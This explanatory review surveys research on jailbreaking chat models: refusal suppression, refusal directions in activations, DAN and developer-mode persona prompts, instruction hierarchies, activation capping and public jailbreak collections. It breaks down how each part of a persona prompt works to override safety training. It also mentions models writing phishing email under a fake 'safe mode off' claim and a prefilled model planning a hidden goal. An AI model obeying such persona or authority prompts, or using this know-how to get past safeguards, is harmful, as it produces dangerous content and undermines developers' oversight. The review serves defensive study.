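The two style prompts in the table are examples of what Wei and colleagues call style injection. They restrict how the model writes without mentioning apologies or disclaimers. Refusals tend to be formal and professionally worded, so a model told to use only short words and no punctuation can't easily produce its usual one.

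This affected GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answered 22 of the 32 requests, far more than GPT-4, which answered seven. The fixed data format was JSON, which programs use to exchange information, and it worked better on GPT-4 than on Claude. The effect of a style rule seems to depend as much on the model as on the rule.

The JSON result also fits more than one explanation. Wei and colleagues discuss style injection under competing objectives but list unusual output formats under mismatched generalisation. A model might answer in JSON because the format rules out its normal refusal, or because its safety training contained few refusals written in JSON.

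### Does the decision change along with the words?

A model that stops using the language of refusal might still be disposed to refuse, or the rules might have weakened that disposition too. Researchers can't tell which from the replies alone, but in open models they can look for an internal signal of refusal.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence for such a signal. The researchers studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each, they took the difference between two average activations and found a single direction that controlled refusal. Removing it from the activations largely stopped the model refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be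 dangerous.

Whether a model refuses therefore depends on something researchers can measure before the model writes a word. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what the direction represents, and that it might be something like harm or danger.

The researchers also measured how the refusal signal changed under one jailbreak, a string of characters that an automated search had found to work on Qwen 1.8B Chat. Across 128 harmful requests, adding the string lowered the signal to about the level seen with harmless requests, while a random string of the same length left it high. The attention heads that contributed most to the signal had shifted their attention from the request to the string. This shows that added text can weaken the signal as well as change the wording of the reply. However, the test covered only one string on one small model, and the string, unlike a ban on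 refusal words, isn't a rule the model could obey.

Other results complicate the idea of a single direction. When Arditi and colleagues edited Llama-2 7B to remove the direction permanently, the model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of 159 test requests without a system message, but to only 22.6% with its default system message, which contains safety guidelines. The edited Qwen 7B answered at a similar rate with or without its system message. In Llama-2, at least, text in the conversation could therefore bring refusals back after the edit. The researchers suspect that the content of the system messages only partly explains the difference between the models, and that models may also differ in how they respond to such messages.

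*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found ranges of directions that control refusal, spanning up to five dimensions, in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, split activations into many narrow features and found that a good defence often had to adjust tens or hundreds of them. But for any fixed setting, those adjustments add up to a single vector, so the number of features doesn't show that one direction is too few to control refusal. It may only show that a simple difference of averages isn't the best direction.

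### A rule that leaves only one letter

Of these studies, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an internal test of refusal suppression, but it studied a rule about answer format. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B the 3,668 multiple-choice questions in WMDP, which cover hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked each question once with its four options and an instruction to reply with a letter, and once as an open question.

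Both models refused some of the open questions but almost never refused to pick a letter. Their choices were also about as accurate on questions they tended to refuse in the open form as on the rest.

The researchers then varied the instructions for 154 questions that Llama usually refused when they were open-ended but answered correctly as multiple choice. They measured the probability that its reply would begin with "I", the first word of 99.5% of its refusals and 1.7% of its other replies. That probability was around 0.5 when the prompt contained only the question and its options. Adding a sentence that described the task left it between 0.34 and 0.52, while adding a rule to reply with only a letter cut it to about 0.05. The rule had the same effect in the system message as in the user's turn, and three different wordings gave similar results.

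An instruction that had no mention of safety made responses about ten times less likely to begin with a refusal. This is close to a direct measurement of the first step that Wei and colleagues proposed.

The internal refusal signal was also weaker for multiple-choice questions. For open questions that Llama usually refused, the similarity between its activations and the refusal direction was about 0.11 to 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match. For the same questions in multiple-choice form, it was about 0.035 to 0.038, barely above the 0.03 for harmless requests. The whole format of the question changed, so we can't attribute the drop to the letter rule alone. The drop was much smaller and noisier in Qwen3-8B.

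Epifantsev and colleagues also switched off the ten attention heads that most strongly promoted an answer letter. In Llama, this raised the probability that the response would open with a refusal from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while switching off randomly chosen heads had little effect. This supports the idea that producing the required answer competes with refusing. But the recovery was small. The correct letter still had a probability of about 0.65 in Llama, and refusals didn't return at all in Qwen3-8B.

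These results may not apply directly to refusal suppression. A model following a rule that permits only one letter can't refuse at all, but a model forbidden to use certain words can still refuse in others. A single letter also reveals much less than a full explanation, and because the reply ends there, the experiment can't test the second step. Safety training may also have included few exam questions, and if so, mismatched generalisation would explain part of the effect.

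A weaker refusal signal also doesn't show that the model now represents the request as harmless. Some jailbreaks leave a model's internal representation of harm intact, although Zhao and colleagues found that persuasive rewording sometimes changed it. The letter experiment measured only refusal, so we can't tell which happened there.

### How a model can still decline

Refusal suppression rules failed more often than they worked, even in 2023. Under these rules, GPT-4 still refused 72% of the curated requests and Claude v1.3 refused 84%. A model can refuse by breaking the rules or by wording its refusal in a way they allow.

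Wei and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 declined a request without apologising or using any of the banned words. Asked for its favourite adult websites, it replied that it was a language model without personal preferences and offered to help with something else. A grader that only looked for stock refusal phrases could easily have counted this as a successful jailbreak.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation for this flexibility in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds, replies that a request is incomplete, and replies to people who treat the model as human. Each kind had its own direction in the model's activations, and some of these directions were almost unrelated. Yet pushing the activations along any of them increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests in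 much the same way. The directions mainly affected how the model refused, such as by citing a policy, asking for missing information or gently deflecting.

If refusals share a common core but can take many forms, banning the words of one form should leave the others available. GPT-4's reply about having no preferences looks like such a substitution, although nobody could check what was happening inside a closed model. Joad and colleagues also found that removing the safety direction suppressed safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, that they could not carry out, or that treated them as human. They studied three open models and did not test whether banning certain words makes a model switch from one form of refusal to another.

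Developers could instead try to make models less likely to follow rules that interfere with refusals, but this may make the models less useful. When Assogba and colleagues strengthened their defence on four open models, scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell roughly in line with the gain in safety. Scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge and problem solving, could stay almost unchanged. This is the expected result if jailbreaks depend on instruction following, but it is only indirect evidence for refusal suppression because none of the study's 13 attacks used that technique alone.

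Models that reason before they reply may have a further advantage, because a rule about the wording of the final answer needn't affect their reasoning. There they could recognise the harm and plan a refusal that fits the rules. This is plausible because Struppek and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B resisted prefilling much better when it had a chance to reason. The letter experiment can't confirm it, because Epifantsev and colleagues switched off Qwen3-8B's reasoning.

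## What do persona and developer-mode prompts do to a model?

Persona prompts are usually longer than other jailbreaks and mix more kinds of instruction. A typical one gives the model a character, explains why the character has no restrictions, and sets rules for its replies. Some of those rules are prefix injection or refusal suppression, so a persona prompt can succeed even if the persona contributes little.

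### The parts of the prompt

The table lists the parts that recur in prompts of the DAN and developer-mode type. Few prompts contain all of them.

| Part | What it adds to the conversation | Simpler jailbreak inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Named character | A name and nature for the model, such as "Do Anything Now" | None |
| Lifted rules | A statement that the developer's restrictions don't bind the character | None |
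| Product mode | A false account of a setting that someone has switched on | None |
| Paired replies | A request for a normal reply and an unrestricted one, each with a label | Prefix injection |
| Ban on declining | Rules against refusing, apologising or adding warnings | Refusal suppression |
| Invented penalties | A loss that follows if the model leaves the character | None |
| Reminders | A phrase for the user to send when the model drops the character | None |

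Asking for two labelled replies probably works much as an agreeable opening does. The model can write its usual refusal under the first label. By the second label, the conversation contains that refusal and a description of how the next reply should differ, so another refusal would fit badly with both. The second label doesn't need to sound agreeable, because the earlier text has given it a meaning. But the model can still decline to write that label.

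The ban on declining is ordinary refusal suppression, but the persona gives a reason for it. If the user has described a character who never refuses, a model that refuses disobeys the instruction and also breaks character.

A user can't carry out the penalties that these prompts threaten, so the threats can affect the model only as text. They may mark the instruction as important, or they may work as part of the story, since a character under threat would plausibly give in.

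Ackles and Whitson (2026), in *Blind Compliance*, give such pressure more weight than most researchers do. They analyse a recent persona prompt, written mainly for Anthropic's Claude, that sets up a romance between the character and the user and treats refusal as a betrayal. They compare this with coercive control, which in research on domestic abuse means a lasting pattern of domination, but make no claim about whether the model experiences anything. Their close reading of this one prompt can identify the forms of pressure in the text but can't show which of them change the model's replies.

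The 2023 experiment can't show this either, because Wei and colleagues altered their refusal suppression rules to find out what made them work but tested the popular role-play prompts whole. To find out what each part of those prompts does, someone would have to remove the parts one at a time and rerun the same requests.

### Obedience to many instructions

The simplest explanation is that a persona prompt is a long list of instructions and the model follows them. Developers train models to follow many instructions at once, and most of the instructions in these prompts are harmless individually. For example, a novelist might ask for a character with a name and habits, and an editor might ask for two versions of a text under separate headings. If a prompt includes ten instructions about character and format, a plain refusal violates all of them.

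This is the competing-objectives account of Wei and colleagues. It fits Epifantsev and colleagues' results with the letter-only rule and Chua and colleagues' measurements of DAN prompts.

Ackles and Whitson argue that the problem goes deeper than instruction following. They think reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give replies that people approve of, which leaves it open to pressure from the user. The argument is plausible but incomplete, because the people who rate replies during safety training also approve of refusals, and they aren't the user in the later conversation. The argument works only if the model has learned to give replies that the current user would approve of, rather than replies that people like the raters would approve of.

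If persona prompts work because the model obeys instructions, the character itself also matters little. If the number of instructions mattered most, a list of unrelated demands should work about as well as a persona. In the 2023 experiment, the cancelled task sometimes worked on GPT-4 but never on Claude v1.3, which also refused the role-play prompts.

Newer models may be harder to overwhelm in this way. Ackles and Whitson report that the writer of the romance prompt thought DAN-like prompts didn't work on a model that could reason about whether its replies matched its training objectives. But he also published examples of Claude Opus 4.6 producing prohibited material in response to his own prompt. Both claims come from someone promoting a jailbreak, and a few selected examples don't show how often the prompt works.

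### Claims of special authority

A developer-mode prompt adds a claim of authorization. The user says, without proof, that the company has switched on a test setting or that the usual policy doesn't cover this conversation. A person who received this claim by email would probably check with someone, but a chat model usually has only the conversation to judge it by.

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argue that models are vulnerable because they often give a user's text the same priority as the system message. They compare this to a computer that runs every program with full privileges. One of their examples resembles a developer-mode prompt. The chatbot has a system message instructing it to be helpful and harmless, but when the user says that a safe mode is off and asks for a phishing email, the chatbot begins to write it.

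Their remedy is to train the model to rank instructions by source, with the system message first, then the user's messages, then text from tools such as web searches. In their scheme the application's developer writes the system message, so there is no separate level for developers. A user can type the words "system message", but in a properly built product they can't add the marker tokens that would move the text out of the user's turn.

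The researchers didn't want a model that ignored users, so they made two kinds of training example. For instructions that agree with the system message, they split a compound request, such as one for a poem of a certain length in Spanish, into pieces and placed the pieces at different levels. They then trained the model to reply as it would have to the whole request.

For instructions that conflict, they did the opposite. Let $s$ be the system message and $u$ the user's conflicting instruction. The researchers obtained a reply that ignored $u$ and trained the model to give that reply when it saw both:

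$$y^* \sim p(\cdot \mid s), \qquad \text{then raise } p_\theta(y^* \mid s, u)$$

For some examples, the researchers instead sampled replies until one obeyed the system message. They trained the model to refuse when it had no sensible way to carry on, such as when a user tells the model it is now DAN.

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version that had similar training without them. In one test, the attacker wrote a false system note inside the user's message, declaring the chat an exception to the usual ethical protocols and asking for a secret password. The comparison model revealed the password, but the model trained on the hierarchy refused. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by over 30%, although the researchers had deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training data.

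That last result is impressive, but the training and test data weren't fully separate. The training data includes the DAN example as a prompt injection, which looks a lot like a jailbreak. The model also did worse than the comparison model on a set of harmless prompts written to resemble jailbreaks. It may have learned to reject prompts for their style as well as for the authority they claim.

Training the model on the ranking worked much better than only explaining it in the system message, although doing both sometimes gave the best results. The model therefore follows the ranking because of its training, and nothing in its design enforces it.

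GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, but OpenAI kept the approach for gpt-oss-20b. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) claims that no published training method had gone beyond three or four levels. It proposes a method for five levels that treats violating a higher level as a more serious error during training.

Ranking instructions by priority settles conflicts between them, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a jailbreak often doesn't conflict with anything earlier in the conversation. If the system message contains nothing about weapons, a user who asks about them in the voice of a character hasn't contradicted it. The model then has to rely on what it learned in training to resist the jailbreak.

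OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, deal with this by ranking the rules. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asks its models to obey users and developers except in specific categories that require a refusal or a safe form of answer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that every policy and instruction has an authority level. Users and developers cannot override the hard rules at the top, which cover behaviour that could contribute to catastrophe or direct physical harm, or that breaks the law. Most of the rest are defaults that people can change.

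This leaves plenty of room for role play. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to insult them, and the model should generally do so even though a lower-ranking policy discourages abuse. By the same logic, a user could give the model a name, a temper and a fictional past. The persona changes the defaults, but a hard rule still forbids giving bomb-making instructions in any persona.

The same logic applies to claimed authority. A user who announces a developer mode is still a user, so the announcement has only a user's rank. Even the application's real developer couldn't lift a hard rule, so for the most dangerous requests the model doesn't need to work out whether the claim is true. The claim's truth matters more for behaviour that a developer may permit but a user may not.

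OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list August 2026 changes to the Spec on teenagers, false premises and how the model describes its own limits, but no change to this ranking. The Spec is a target, though, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully meet it. Training can lag behind the text and can't cover every situation, and a model can learn to give the right replies for reasons that fail in new settings, which a persona prompt can easily create.

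The idea that a model wrongly treats a prompt as having authority explains developer-mode prompts better than other persona prompts, because many of the others claim no authority. They ask the model to play an extremist or a criminal, and then ask what such a person would know.

### The model as a player of roles

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds propose thinking of a chat model as playing a part. Ackles and Whitson summarise the idea as a model that maintains many possible characters at once and narrows them down as the conversation goes on. On this view, none of these characters is the base model's true self.

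If that's right, persona prompts get the safety-trained model to produce text for a different character, and the user has written much of that character. People who share these prompts would then be wrong to describe them as freeing an honest model that the company has silenced.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops the idea into an account of training. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text by many kinds of people, fictional characters and machines, and predicting well requires some representation of what each is like. Later training refines one character, called the Assistant, which users mostly talk to. The paper does not present this account as original and credits Shanahan and colleagues, among others.

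One way to write the idea is as a sum over characters $c$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c)$$

In an invented example, the Assistant gives a harmful answer 1% of the time and an unrestricted character gives one 70% of the time. Without a persona prompt, the Assistant has 99.9% of the weight, so the model gives a harmful answer about 1.1% of the time. If a persona prompt moves half the weight to the unrestricted character, the rate rises to about 36%, even though the Assistant's own rate is still 1%.

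Safety training could lower the 1% almost to zero without changing the 70%, because its examples mostly show the Assistant declining. A developer can also train directly on harmful role play, as Anthropic apparently did with Claude v1.3. The sum is a simplification, because a reply can mix the Assistant's voice with a character's, and a long one can move between them.

The evidence that Marks and colleagues collect is mostly about training, but it is relevant to the general idea. A model trained to write insecure code in reply to simple programming tasks can also begin to express a wish to harm people, although nothing in the code expresses such a wish. This wider change doesn't appear when the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, even though the code is essentially the same. This makes sense if training changes how the model represents the Assistant's character, since writing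 insecure code on request isn't a sign of malice.

In another of their examples, which is closer to a jailbreak, they prefilled Claude Opus 4's reasoning with the start of a sentence about hiding a secret goal, and the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. Paperclip-making is a stock goal in writing about dangerous AI, and they find it extremely implausible that the model's later training encouraged it. A prompt that casts the model as a freed machine might draw on the same stories. This is only a guess, but it would help explain why DAN needs so little description.

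The role-play account is hard to test because it fits either result. A model that complies can be described as playing the character, and one that refuses as playing the Assistant. Marks and colleagues admit that it's often difficult to decide whether a behaviour counts as evidence, and they are unsure how complete the account is. The account would be more convincing if someone could measure which character a model was playing without looking at whether it complied.

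### Finding the Assistant inside a model

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) try to do this in *The Assistant Axis* with three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles with help from Claude Sonnet 4, ranging from editor and consultant to ghost and hive. They wrote five system prompts for each role and combined each prompt with 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work, to get 1,200 replies per role.

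A second model, GPT-4.1 mini, labeled each reply as playing the role fully, partly or not at all. For each role, the researchers grouped full and partial performances separately and discarded any group with fewer than ten replies. They averaged the first model's internal activations over all the words of the replies in each remaining group to get one vector per group.

They also collected 1,200 replies to the same questions from the model as itself, using neutral system prompts or none. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two averages:

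$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{Assistant}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{fully playing another role})$$

The second average gives each role equal weight. The method resembles the one for the harmfulness and refusal directions, but it compares characters and uses questions that aren't harmful requests.

The subtraction would produce a direction from any data. Stronger evidence comes from a separate analysis, which searched for the direction along which the role vectors differ most and found nearly the same one. At the middle layer of every model, the similarity between the two directions was above 0.71, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On the direction found by the separate analysis, evaluators, reviewers and consultants lay towards one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans towards the other. The roles' positions on it were similar across the three models, with correlations above 0.92.

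Part of the axis seems to predate chat training. When the researchers added the direction to the activations of two base models, the models became more likely to complete a sentence about their job with work such as therapy or consulting. This supports the claim that the Assistant is built from human types in the pretraining data.

To test whether the axis affects role play, the researchers pushed activations along it while the models wrote. They used 50 roles that the models normally adopted while still identifying as an AI. When pushed away from the Assistant, Qwen stopped introducing itself as a language model and claimed to be an economist born in São Paulo. Pushing further made the replies theatrical or mystical in ways that varied by model.

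They then tested jailbreaks from an existing collection of prompts that assign the model a character likely to comply with harmful requests. They sampled 1,100 pairs of a persona and a question across 44 categories of harm. The three models gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of the pairs, compared with between 0.5% and 4.5% when the questions were asked without the persona.

That is a very large effect, and the examples Lu and colleagues show look simpler than DAN. One casts the model as a violent environmental extremist and then asks how to disrupt businesses. If the rest of the collection is similar, a character can produce most of the effect without paired replies or a false product mode, which supports the role-play account.

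These rates need careful interpretation. The researchers put the persona in the system message, which a model trained to rank its instructions has more reason to obey. A user who typed the same words into a chat window might have less success. Some of the questions also ask for a point of view, such as how to design institutions around the supposed limitations of women. A hateful answer to such a question is harmful, but it's a different kind of failure from giving instructions for a weapon. Another model graded the replies and agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 of them.

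Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced harmful answers. The models rarely refused outright. They usually stayed on topic and gave a harmless answer. For example, a model playing the environmental extremist recommended boycotts and reports to regulators. This suggests that the axis isn't just the refusal direction, since steering along that direction makes models refuse. Steering away from the Assistant raised the rate of harmful answers slightly, but the rate was already high and had little room to rise.

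### Distance from the Assistant is only part of the story

A model can be far from the Assistant without giving harmful answers. Lu and colleagues asked Qwen to play each of the 275 roles while answering one of ten unrelated questions, then followed every reply with each of 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the model answered the harmful question harmfully. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation.

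How harmful the answers are also depends partly on the character. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant on the axis, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Replies near the Assistant end were very rarely harmful, so the axis seems better at identifying safe conversations than at predicting which unusual ones will become harmful.

The study also gives a possible reason why persona prompts contain reminders. In long simulated conversations, the model's position on the axis depended mainly on what the user had just written, and ordinary requests for technical help tended to keep it near the Assistant. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply.

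In a single example that the researchers present as an illustration, the user asked Qwen to play a broker of inside information. Qwen at first complied with unethical requests and moved away from the Assistant persona. After a series of requests for practical explanations, it drifted back, and when the user then asked about a fake passport, it refused in half of the repeated runs. The original instruction was still in the conversation, but it influenced the model less.

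### Capping the activations

Steering a model towards the Assistant all the time could damage its ordinary work, which often includes harmless role play. Lu and colleagues therefore tried activation capping, which intervenes only when the activations fall too far from the Assistant. The update at each chosen layer is

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\, 0)$$

Here $\langle h, v \rangle$ measures how far the activation $h$ lies along the axis $v$, which is scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the lowest value allowed. If $\tau$ is 5 and $\langle h, v \rangle$ is 7, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If $\langle h, v \rangle$ is 3, the minimum is −2, so the update adds $2v$ to the activation and raises $\langle h, v \rangle$ to 5. The components of $h$ perpendicular to $v$ stay the same.

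The researchers chose $\tau$ from the distribution of 912,000 replies collected while mapping the roles. The 25th percentile gave the best balance of safety and ability, and it was close to the average for the Assistant's own replies. Capping one layer wasn't enough, and the best settings covered 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, both past the middle of the network.

With these settings, the rate of harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60% according to the paper, or roughly 50% according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The models showed no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

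The 60% reduction is relative. If the starting rates were those of the earlier test, the models would still give harmful answers to between 26% and 35% of the jailbreaks, many times the rate for the same questions without a persona. The true result may also be slightly worse, because the researchers appear to have chosen the settings using the same kinds of jailbreak and the same tests of ability that they used to measure the result. Testing on a new set of prompts would be a fairer check.

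Even so, capping is some of the better evidence that obedience doesn't fully explain why persona prompts work. If they worked only because models follow instructions, a method that blocked more than half of their success should make models noticeably worse at following instructions. Assogba and colleagues found that trade-off with their defence, but Lu and colleagues mostly avoided it with capping, using the same instruction-following test, IFEval. IFEval checks things like format and length, though, so a capped model might still be worse at following an instruction to write a convincing villain.

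The capped version of Qwen accepted the role of the information broker, but then steered the user towards legal alternatives or declined. At least in this conversation, the model could evidently play a character without supplying what the character would, which is encouraging for anyone who wants models to write fiction.

Lu and colleagues say that their list of roles is probably incomplete and that a single straight direction likely misses part of what makes up the Assistant. Some of it may be in the weights and never show up in the activations they measured. They also acknowledge as a limitation that their long conversations used other models in place of human users.

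Ackles and Whitson object more generally that research on persona jailbreaks scores individual replies and neglects the relationship that develops between user and model. The test with 1,100 jailbreaks is open to that objection. The long conversations partly address it. They also showed movement away from the Assistant when simulated users disclosed emotional distress, even without a jailbreak.

Like Any-Depth Alignment, capping works only if whoever runs the model applies it. Lu and colleagues describe using capping in a real product as an open challenge.

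The largest uncertainty is whether any of this holds for the most capable models. None of the three was a frontier model, and the researchers switched off Qwen's reasoning. Reasoning might help a model recognize that a persona is a ploy, but the model could also start playing the part in its reasoning and continue in its reply.

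## Where do the public collections come from, and what is in them?

Ordinary users wrote most of the best-known persona prompts and posted them online for others to copy. Researchers who later collected them call them "in the wild" prompts because people wrote them for their own use, not for an experiment.

### Jailbreak Chat and the early forums

In the months after ChatGPT's release, users shared jailbreaks mainly on Reddit's user-run forums and on Discord servers, which are chat groups that people join by invitation.

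In early 2023, a 22-year-old computer science student named Alex Albert set up Jailbreak Chat, a website for jailbreak prompts. He collected prompts from Reddit and other forums and added some of his own (Metz, 2023, *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*). Visitors could submit prompts, try other people's, and vote them up or down according to how well they worked.

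Researchers soon came to rely on the site, and Wei and colleagues used its rankings to choose their four role-play prompts. But votes are a weak measure because they don't show which question the voter asked or how many times they tried, and a prompt could keep votes it earned on an older version of ChatGPT. Metz reports that one prompt on the site, which cast the chatbot as an evil confidant, worked only occasionally on the newly released GPT-4.

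Besides seeking dangerous information, people used these prompts for harmless tasks. Albert also used them to imitate Hemingway, and a professor used one to make ChatGPT predict the winner of a basketball tournament. OpenAI told Metz that it encouraged people to push the limits of its models, but that it might suspend or ban those who kept breaking its rules. Its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company was considering a bounty programme to pay people for reporting weaknesses.

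### A collection from 14 sources

Jailbreak Chat stopped updating after May 2023. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes 79 prompts from it in a much larger collection, which covers December 2022 to December 2023.

| Kind of platform | Sources | Prompts | Jailbreaks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reddit forums | 3 | 1,055 | 425 |
| Discord servers | 6 | 1,106 | 469 |
| Websites | 3 | 12,763 | 509 |
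| Existing open datasets | 2 | 216 | 2 |
| Total | 14 | 15,140 | 1,405 |

The researchers relied mostly on users to say which prompts were jailbreaks. They looked for labels such as "Jailbreak" or "Bypass" on Reddit and Discord, and for a tag or keyword on two of the websites. They counted every prompt from Jailbreak Chat and from a Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking as a jailbreak. Only the two existing datasets had no such labels, so two of the researchers sorted those by hand.

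Jailbreaks make up 9.3% of the collection, but this figure doesn't measure how common they were among shared prompts. For instance, all 176 prompts from the largest Reddit forum were jailbreaks because the researchers took only posts with the relevant labels.

To check the users' labels, three people independently classified a random sample of 200 supposed jailbreaks and 200 regular prompts. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.925:

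$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P$ is how often pairs of labellers agreed and $P_e$ is how often they would have agreed by chance. If they labelled about half of the prompts as jailbreaks, $P_e$ was about 0.5, so they agreed roughly 96% of the time.

This shows that people can recognise a jailbreak fairly consistently, but kappa doesn't measure how often the three agreed with the original users. The sample was also too small to rule out a fair number of missed jailbreaks. Even if all 200 sampled regular prompts had passed the check, up to about 1.5% of the full 13,735 (around 200 prompts) could still have been jailbreaks.

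### Groups of similar prompts

Shen and colleagues then grouped the jailbreaks by wording. For every pair, they calculated the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. A common way to convert this distance $d$ into a similarity is

$$s(a,b) = 1 - \frac{d(a,b)}{\max(|a|,|b|)}$$

where $|a|$ is the length of text $a$. On this scale, two 2,000-character prompts that are 600 edits apart have a similarity of 0.7.

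The researchers linked prompts with a similarity above 0.5 and used the Louvain algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups. The algorithm looks for groups whose members have stronger links with each other than chance would predict, by trying to maximise

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i,c_j)$$

$A_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between prompts $i$ and $j$, $k_i$ is the total strength of prompt $i$'s links, and $m$ is the total strength of all links. The last term is 1 if the two prompts are in the same group and 0 otherwise.

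This gave 131 groups of prompts, which the paper calls communities. About nine in ten contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small groups appeared on two sources, involved two accounts and lasted 42 days, compared with seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days for the larger ones. Shen and colleagues suggest that people copy and adapt the prompts that work. That is plausible, but a group with more prompts would tend to cover more sources and a longer period anyway.

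The researchers read the 11 largest groups and named them. The table describes ten of them.

| Group | What marks its prompts |
|---|---|
| Basic | The original DAN character, with repeated claims that it has no rules |
| Advanced | Several methods together, including a pretended developer mode |
| Start Prompt | A distinctive opening that sets the model's behaviour |
| Guidelines | A new set of rules in place of the developer's |
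| Toxic | A demand for profanity in every sentence |
| Opposite | Two roles, the second of which contradicts the first |
| Virtualization | A fictional world that contains the other instructions |
| Exception | A claim that normal ethical rules don't apply to this conversation |
| Anarchy | A push towards unethical or amoral replies |
| Narrative | A demand for answers in the form of a story |

The eleventh, Fictional, was one of several groups that spread on websites late in 2023.

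Many of these descriptions overlap because edit distance compares the wording of prompts and ignores how they work. Two prompts could describe the same character in different words and end up in different groups. Length also matters. Basic prompts averaged 426 tokens and Advanced ones 934, so even if a typical Advanced prompt contained the whole of a typical Basic one, their similarity would be only about 0.46 on the formula above. The figure of 131 therefore depends on the grouping method and the cut-off, and isn't a count of distinct ways to jailbreak a model.

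Jailbreaks in the collection averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of regular prompts, and tended to get longer over the year. Their length peaked in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updated versions of ChatGPT. Users may have added text to get round stronger defences, but three matching months are weak evidence that the updates caused the peaks.

The researchers also used a language model to turn each prompt into numbers representing its meaning, then plotted the results in two dimensions. Most jailbreaks landed near harmless prompts for games and role play. Such a plot can misrepresent distances, but the result makes sense for persona prompts and suggests why a filter that looks for prompts similar in meaning to known jailbreaks would also flag harmless ones.

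### Who shared them, and where they spread

Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 did so only once. Another 28 kept working on jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared an average of nine each. These 3.5% of accounts contributed roughly 18% of the jailbreaks. The most active account posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days, and its owner moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard as those became available.

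The early prompt groups usually started on Reddit or Discord. The first Basic prompt in the collection appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later. Groups reached websites last, on average 23 days after first appearing elsewhere. Anarchy prompts took much longer to spread from Discord, reaching a website after 109 days and Reddit after 142. Some Discord users had asked others not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

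From September 2023, websites supplied more than 75% of newly collected jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues see this as a shift in users' habits, but gaps in their data weaken the evidence for a general shift. Their data from Jailbreak Chat end in May and their data from another website end in June, so every later website prompt came from a single site. Their Reddit data also stop at the end of November, which inflates the website share for December.

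### Sorting prompts by method

Two other teams sorted collected prompts by hand, and their results seem to disagree. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) classified 97% of its prompts as "pretending", while *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) classified 31% of its prompts as "role play".

Liu and colleagues took 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat, while Yu and colleagues gathered 448 from forums, websites, Discord and code repositories. Much of the difference in what they report, though, comes from how each team defined its categories. The table shows where each team would put some common features.

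| Feature | Liu and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A named character | Pretending | Role play |
| A pretended special mode | Privilege escalation | Virtual AI simulation |
| A stated research purpose | Pretending | Disguised intent |
| A text for the model to continue | Attention shifting | Structured response |
| A request written as a program | Attention shifting | Structured response |
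| Several methods together | Every type that applies | Hybrid strategies |
| Rules against refusing | No separate category | No separate category |

Liu and colleagues let a prompt belong to several types. They classed 18% of prompts as privilege escalation and 6% as attention shifting, and most of those also involved pretending. Yu and colleagues put each prompt in one category, with a separate category for mixtures. Their largest category, virtual AI simulation, has 218 prompts that ask the model to pretend to be a different AI or a less restricted version of itself. These and the 141 role-play prompts make up 80% of the collection. Both studies therefore found that most collected prompts ask the model to be someone or something else.

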